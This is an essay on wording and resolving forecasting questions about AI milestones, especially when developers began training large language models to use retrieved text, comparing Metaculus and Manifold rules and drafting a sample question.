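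Architecture questions also leave more room for argument about what counts. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 98% chance to Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), which concerns 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market on almost the same proposition, stood at 64% in April 2026. The difference may come partly from the six months between the two forecasts, the different groups of forecasters, or uncertainty about whether a model that mixes transformer layers with other kinds still counts as a transformer.

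There are too few cases to measure a bias in forecasts of architecture milestones. Forecasters predicted a date only for the open-model question, and an unbiased median is as likely to be too early as too late. If the medians were unbiased, six misses in a row on the same side would have a probability of about 3%. The questions in the table are also a selection of similar cases, not a random sample, and several depend on the decisions of the same few companies.

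The larger studies give better reason to expect some forecasting error, but they mix forecasts of benchmarks, prices, paper counts and company decisions. They are a reasonable basis for widening the range of dates for the retrieval milestone, but not for moving the median earlier because experts underestimated benchmark scores, or later because an open model took six months longer than expected.

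## How are such questions judged, and how should this one be worded?

A forecast can't be scored until someone decides what happened. For the retrieval milestone, that person could date it to December 2021 or leave the question open, so a forecaster needs to know who will decide and by what rules. Metaculus and Manifold, which host most of the comparable questions, have very different rules.

### Metaculus: the text comes first

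Metaculus administrators follow the written resolution criteria whenever they can, even if the question's author intended something else. Metaculus justifies this by fairness to forecasters. Two people may read the criteria carefully and reach different, equally reasonable interpretations. If the administrators then choose one, the person who held the other gets a poor score through no fault of their own. Administrators give less weight to the background text on a question page and follow the criteria where the two conflict.

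Administrators can clarify a question while it is open, but this may lower the scores of people who have already forecast. They are most willing to clarify soon after the question opens, or when the clarification adds detail without changing the meaning much. A complaint about unclear wording needs stronger evidence if nobody raised it before the question closed. Metaculus may change a resolution that later proves wrong given what people could have known at the time.

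Some of Metaculus's default rules would affect a question about retrieval. A "when" question resolves to the date the event met the criteria, even if conclusive evidence appears later. If the criteria require only a month, Metaculus uses the middle of that month. If a named source disappears, administrators look for an equivalent unless the criteria forbid it.

Metaculus also had trouble with a question about an event that had already happened. It asked whether Facebook would, before 2026, add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The question resolved as ambiguous because Facebook had added one before it opened, which its author didn't know. A question asking today when a developer will first train a large model to use search would have the same problem, because OpenAI did it in 2021.

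### Manifold: the creator decides

On Manifold, whoever creates a market resolves it. According to Manifold's FAQ, creators may use their own judgment, so a market can be about something subjective, such as whether its creator will enjoy something. Creators can also resolve a yes-or-no market to a percentage, though the FAQ generally recommends choosing one outcome.

When a market is canceled, which Manifold calls resolving it to N/A, traders get their play money back and lose any profit from shares they sold early. Only moderators and staff can cancel a market, and Manifold tells creators in its FAQ not to rely on this.

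Moderators can overturn a creator's decision, but Manifold instructs them to do so only in fairly clear cases. If everyone agrees that a resolution contradicts the criteria, a moderator can correct it. If the resolution is defensible, "even if poorly", moderators may comment on it but not change it. A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous resolution normally gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is obvious. When the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on an interpretation, or the market resolves to N/A.

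Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* says creators should clarify vague criteria and not exploit technicalities in their own markets. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, some users want fewer cancellations and discuss having a panel of moderators set a fair probability instead. One user notes that the market price could serve as that probability under certain assumptions, but not if traders saw the cancellation coming.

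Suppose a question asks when a developer will "train" a large model to use retrieval but doesn't define "train", and half the forecasters count WebGPT while the other half count only pretraining. On Manifold, either answer is defensible, so the creator's choice stands, and traders have to predict how the creator will read the question as well as what developers will do. On Metaculus, this disagreement is a reason to annul the question.

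### The 100-trillion-parameter questions

Barnett (2020) asked on Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* Such a model would be nearly 6,000 times the size of the largest dense language model of the time. The question drew 203 forecasters and resolved yes on 28 March 2022, almost four years before the deadline, with a displayed forecast of 90%.

The model that settled the question was probably BaGuaLu, a Chinese system built for the newest Sunway supercomputer, judging by its size and timing. South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first brain scale AI model* gave its size as 174 trillion parameters. That article came out some months after the resolution, so the administrators must have used an earlier account.

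It is unclear how far anyone had trained a model of that size. *Trends in China's LLMs* lists BaGuaLu at 14.5 trillion parameters, about a seventh of the threshold. Both figures could be right if the researchers mostly worked with the smaller model and ran the larger one just long enough to show that the supercomputer could handle it. The newspaper first describes the supercomputer as having "run" the larger model and then as having trained it.

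The word "trained" doesn't specify whether a few training steps are enough or the model has to be useful. A run of a few steps updates a model's weights, so it is literally training, but someone who asked this question in 2020 probably wanted to know when developers would have a useful model with 100 trillion parameters.

Ten months later, Metaculus opened a narrower question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), which would exclude BaGuaLu because it is a mixture-of-experts model. The community put the chance at 28% at one point and at 15% in late 2025. No publicly known dense model came close to the threshold by the deadline of 1 January 2026, so the answer should be no. This judgment is based on the public record, not on the platform's recorded resolution.

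Adding "dense" was a mistake because it excluded mixture-of-experts models, which developers of very large models have increasingly used, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2 and SKT for A.X K2. The narrower question would have resolved no even if a developer had fully trained an excellent mixture-of-experts model with 100 trillion parameters. Requiring a minimum standard of performance would have been closer to what most people wanted to know.

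A later market, Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), has such a standard. Only models that are "pretty good" count. The standard is vague, but the market's example, that uploading 100 trillion random weights would not count, shows that it is meant to exclude models that are large but useless.

Manifold users also bet on the original milestone, in a market titled *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*. A trader asked whether it would count to merge 1,400 copies of Meta's Llama 2 into a mixture of experts and train the result briefly. The reply was yes, if the total reached 100 trillion. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so 1,400 separate copies would total 98 trillion, and 1,430 would be enough.

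Another trader in that market said the public record was 10 trillion parameters. A list of related markets in Manifold's *How many parameters will the cutting edge foundation model have in 2030?* shows the price at 6%, although Metaculus had resolved its question yes in 2022. The two platforms' questions had nearly the same wording, but most of Manifold's traders seem not to have believed that the event had already happened.

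### A market that excludes WebGPT

Manifold's *Will retrieval-augmented-generation (RAG) still be used in 2026?* is more directly about retrieval. The market resolves no if prominent companies such as Microsoft, Google or Perplexity publicly turn away from the technique, and yes if it is still the state of the art at the end of the year. All forms of retrieval-augmented generation count, but agents that can look up sources on their own do not.

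These rules leave gaps because a technique can remain in wide use without being the state of the art, and companies can drop it without an announcement. The exclusion of agents is even harder to apply. One trader pointed out that Perplexity's Pro Search already rewrites a question as several queries, and asked whether that made it an agent. Another user agreed that the term was vague and suggested counting a system if a fixed series of functions retrieves text and then runs the model, but not if the model itself decides to browse.

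By that distinction, GopherCite counts, because its software always sent the user's question to Google. WebGPT is excluded as an agent, even though it was the first large model known to meet the milestone on the middle reading. BlenderBot 3 is hard to place, because the model decides whether to search and writes the query, but only within a fixed sequence of tasks.

In a comment, someone who is apparently the creator says the market should show whether companies building retrieval engines are making good medium-term bets. An agent that browses still needs something to search, so those companies could prosper even if agents replace every older system and the market resolves no. The price was 71% with 18 traders, but which of these outcomes the traders had in mind is hard to know.

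### When developers don't publish the facts

Traders on Manifold's *End of pre-training era for language models* bet on whether, before 2026, a developer would use more computing to fine-tune a leading model, including all reinforcement learning, than to pretrain it. If the answer is unclear at the deadline, the creator waits a year, and if it is still unclear, the market resolves to N/A. The creator reopened the market on 9 January 2026 and offered to resolve it early if someone produced computing figures for a 2025 training run. One trader suggested xAI's Grok 4 but called the evidence weak.

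Waiting gives a developer time to publish, or outsiders time to work out the answer. But the creator can't carry out the planned fallback alone, since only moderators and staff can now cancel a market. The creator also expected that the boundary between training stages might disappear. If all leading models began receiving reinforcement learning during initial training, the market would probably end as ambiguous.

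Even a simple question can also stay open if the number needed to resolve it isn't published. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* has rules for OpenAI going out of business, merging with another company, or not releasing GPT-5 by 2030. Those rules don't resolve the question if OpenAI releases the model but keeps its size secret. In May 2026, nine months after the release, the market was still open at 93%.

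One solution is to use outside estimates. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks about a model trained with at least 10²⁷ computing operations. It relies on the developer's statement if there is one and otherwise on an estimate from the research organization Epoch AI. This works reasonably well for quantities such as computing, which outsiders can estimate from chips and training time, but much less well for determining the training stage at which retrieval began.

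Metaculus also asks when a developer will first release a model that uses "neuralese recurrence", which means reasoning by feeding its internal vectors back into itself instead of writing its thoughts out as text. Forty forecasters gave a median date of 26 June 2027, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and February 2029. Metaculus lists this question beside NMorrison's *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (2023).

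A company could release a closed model trained to use retrieval without disclosing it, and users would see only the model's final answers. If the company released the weights and code, an engineer could find the retrieval loop. Retrieval during pretraining can be even harder to detect, because Retro 48B without its encoder looks like any other model.

Some question writers avoid claims that outsiders couldn't resolve. The creator of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, for example, left out whether OpenAI has a secret model helping with its research. A question may go unresolved even when forecasters are confident. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) was annulled with the community forecast at 90%.

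### What the default does to a forecast

The rule for judging a question when evidence is missing can change a forecast more than the technology does. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that a developer will pretrain a model of 100 billion parameters with retrieval by a deadline. If one does, there is a 50% chance that public evidence will show it. If none does, there is only a 10% chance that anyone can establish this, because every capable developer would have to describe its pretraining.

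The chance of proof that it happened is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and the chance of proof that it didn't is 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. That leaves a 74% chance of no proof either way.

| Rule if the evidence is missing | Best forecast | Chance that the question counts |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve no | 20% | 100% |
| Annul | 20/26 = 77% | 26% |

The same belief leads to a forecast of 20% under a default of no and 77% under annulment, and the asker wanted 40%. Annulment removes mostly cases in which the answer was no, so it is less cautious than it seems. Metaculus warns against this kind of imbalance, where a question can realistically end only in yes or annulment. A default of no is better here, provided the title makes clear that people are forecasting *published evidence*.

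### How often careful wording fails

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how often carefully checked questions fail. Language-model agents wrote 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025, based on 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and ease of resolution. The researchers kept only questions with the best rating on all three, and 1,499 remained after they removed duplicates.

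In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and one running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 helped with the 131 on which they disagreed. An expert then resolved a random 100 by hand, concluded that 3 needed annulment, and found 4 errors in the automatic resolutions. For k failures among n questions, Bosse and colleagues estimated the underlying rate as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

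Laplace's rule again gives the estimates, which are 4/102, or 3.9%, for annulments and 5/102, or 4.9%, for errors. The paper's claims that about 96% of its questions are unambiguous and verifiable and that about 95% are resolved correctly come from these estimates.

Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's annulment rate at about 8% and conclude that their system matches or exceeds human question writers. The evidence that it exceeds them is weak. The 95% interval for the system's annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes 8%. Its questions also lasted three months at most, while some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the system's questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

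All three questions that needed annulment lacked data, one because a US government shutdown had stopped its source from publishing and two because their named sources did not publish the required figures. A question about closed models could easily lack data too. The automatic resolver annulled only one of the three, and only 5 of the full set of 1,499 questions. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search-result snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A resolver that does this might treat a product's ability to search as proof that the developer trained it to search.

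### A draft of the retrieval question

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend defining terms, covering edge cases and adding a fallback. A question should also pass the "clairvoyance test": someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. "Train to use retrieval" fails this test unless the question defines it. Administrators normally reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which rules out any criterion that requires experiments on the model. The expert working for Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question.

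The draft below uses the middle reading and could have opened on 1 July 2021.

> **When will a developer first publish evidence that it has trained a language model of at least 100 billion parameters to use retrieved text?**
>
> This question resolves to the date (UTC) of the first public document that, alone or together with earlier documents, shows that one model meets conditions 1 to 3. If no such document appears before January 1, 2032, it resolves as later than the range.
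>
> 1. *Training stage.* At any stage of training, software gave the language model text from a store or search engine outside its weights, and the developer deliberately updated those weights based on what the model then predicted or did. Training only a separate retriever, using retrieval only to order training documents, or having the model look up trained vectors in its own weights does not count.
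> 2. *Parameter count.* The model had at least 100 billion parameters during this training. The count includes all weights in its network, even those it does not use for every token, but excludes separate retrievers, other models and external datastores.
> 3. *Working model.* The developer released the model or published at least one test result for it with retrieval.
> 4. *Accepted evidence.* Technical reports, model cards, code and official posts from the developer count. A product's ability to search does not show how the developer trained it.
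> 5. *Undisclosed facts.* If the developer has not published the parameter count, an estimate from an independent research organization counts if the organization explains its method and the whole stated range is at or above 100 billion. Estimates cannot replace evidence for condition 1. A model with a missing fact does not count until a document supplies that fact.
> 6. *Fallback.* If these conditions do not settle how to treat a new design, administrators choose the interpretation that best fits the question's purpose, which is to find out when developers began teaching very large models to work with outside text. They annul the question only if the purpose does not settle it either.

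The publication date is easy to check, whereas developers rarely publish the day they finished training. Google may have trained LaMDA before OpenAI trained WebGPT, but the draft question resolves the same way in either case. A late disclosure counts from its own publication date, so administrators never have to change an earlier resolution. The draft needs to state explicitly that it is about published evidence because, according to its approval checklist, Metaculus otherwise assumes that a question is about the true answer and treats any named source as a substitute for it.

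Condition 3 and the word "deliberately" guard against the trivial pathways listed in Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*. Without them, someone could claim the milestone by fine-tuning a large open model for one step on a single search result, or because a web crawl happened to contain transcripts of searches. Requiring a minimum number of training examples would be stricter, but it would exclude a developer that trained on millions of searches and never published the number.

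With an end date of 2032, the elapsed-time formula puts about 9% of the probability beyond the range, which seems small enough.

A version of the question for the strict reading could open now. Its first condition would begin "While the model was still learning to predict general text, and before any instruction tuning". If a developer mixed instructions into its pretraining data, the boundary between the two stages would be unclear, and administrators would probably have to use the fallback.

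### Three models under the draft

WebGPT, Kimi K2 and o3 test different clauses. The table treats each as if it were the only candidate.

| Model | Training stage | Parameter count | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | fine-tuning on recorded web browsing | 175 billion | mid-December 2021 |
| Kimi K2 | tool training, but no confirmation that any tool fetched outside text | 1 trillion | does not count yet |
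| o3 | probably trained with search, based on OpenAI's description of related models | unpublished | does not count without a suitable estimate |

WebGPT is easy. One paper gives its size, describes the training and reports test results, so an administrator could finish well within 15 minutes.

If Moonshot confirmed that Kimi K2's training included real search results, the question would resolve to the date of that confirmation rather than the model's release in July 2025. Forecasters can't be expected to predict facts that never become public, so this rule is justified even though it seems harsh.

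An outside estimate could settle o3's size. The evidence about its training is only indirect, so some administrators would accept it and others would want a statement about o3 itself. The draft leaves that to their judgment, and adding a paragraph on indirect evidence would probably create new borderline cases.

None of the three would resolve the strict version, and a single undisclosed pretraining run could make that version's recorded answer years too late.

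### What precision leaves out

A question can have a clear answer that doesn't tell the person who asked what they wanted to know. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes this as a gap between a question's letter and its spirit. The draft has such a gap. If another model invented all the search results in Kimi K2's training, Kimi K2 would fail condition 1 even if it had learned to search the real web very well. Someone worried about large models acting on the internet would care about that skill, not about where the training results came from.

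Broader wording could include that case, but forecasters would then disagree about how far the wording extends. Platforms generally respond to ambiguity by invalidating the question or giving an arbiter the final say. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regular sales, and the two sides needed an arbiter. An arbiter can respect the purpose of a bet, but earlier forecasters have to guess how the arbiter will decide.

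*Systematizing epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details in advance and stating principles that someone applies later. A reader commenting on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the obvious answer on a technicality, while the average Manifold market is too vague. But the reader adds that if every market had to be as precise as a Metaculus question, many people wouldn't bother to ask anything.

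The retrieval question should set explicit rules for the points that past cases show will cause arguments, including the training stage, the parameter count and secret model sizes. Letting the judge decide which training stage counts could change the date by years. The judge's discretion does much less damage if it covers only designs that nobody has thought of yet.

Asking several questions would close the remaining gap more easily than adding clauses to one. In its guidelines, Metaculus suggests replacing a broad question with several specific ones, and its platform can show related questions on one page and score each separately. A group on retrieval could include one question about its use in pretraining, one about its use at any stage of training, and one about search skill as measured by a public web-browsing test. The last would include a model that had practiced on invented pages,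 and it could be judged without knowing how the developer trained the model.
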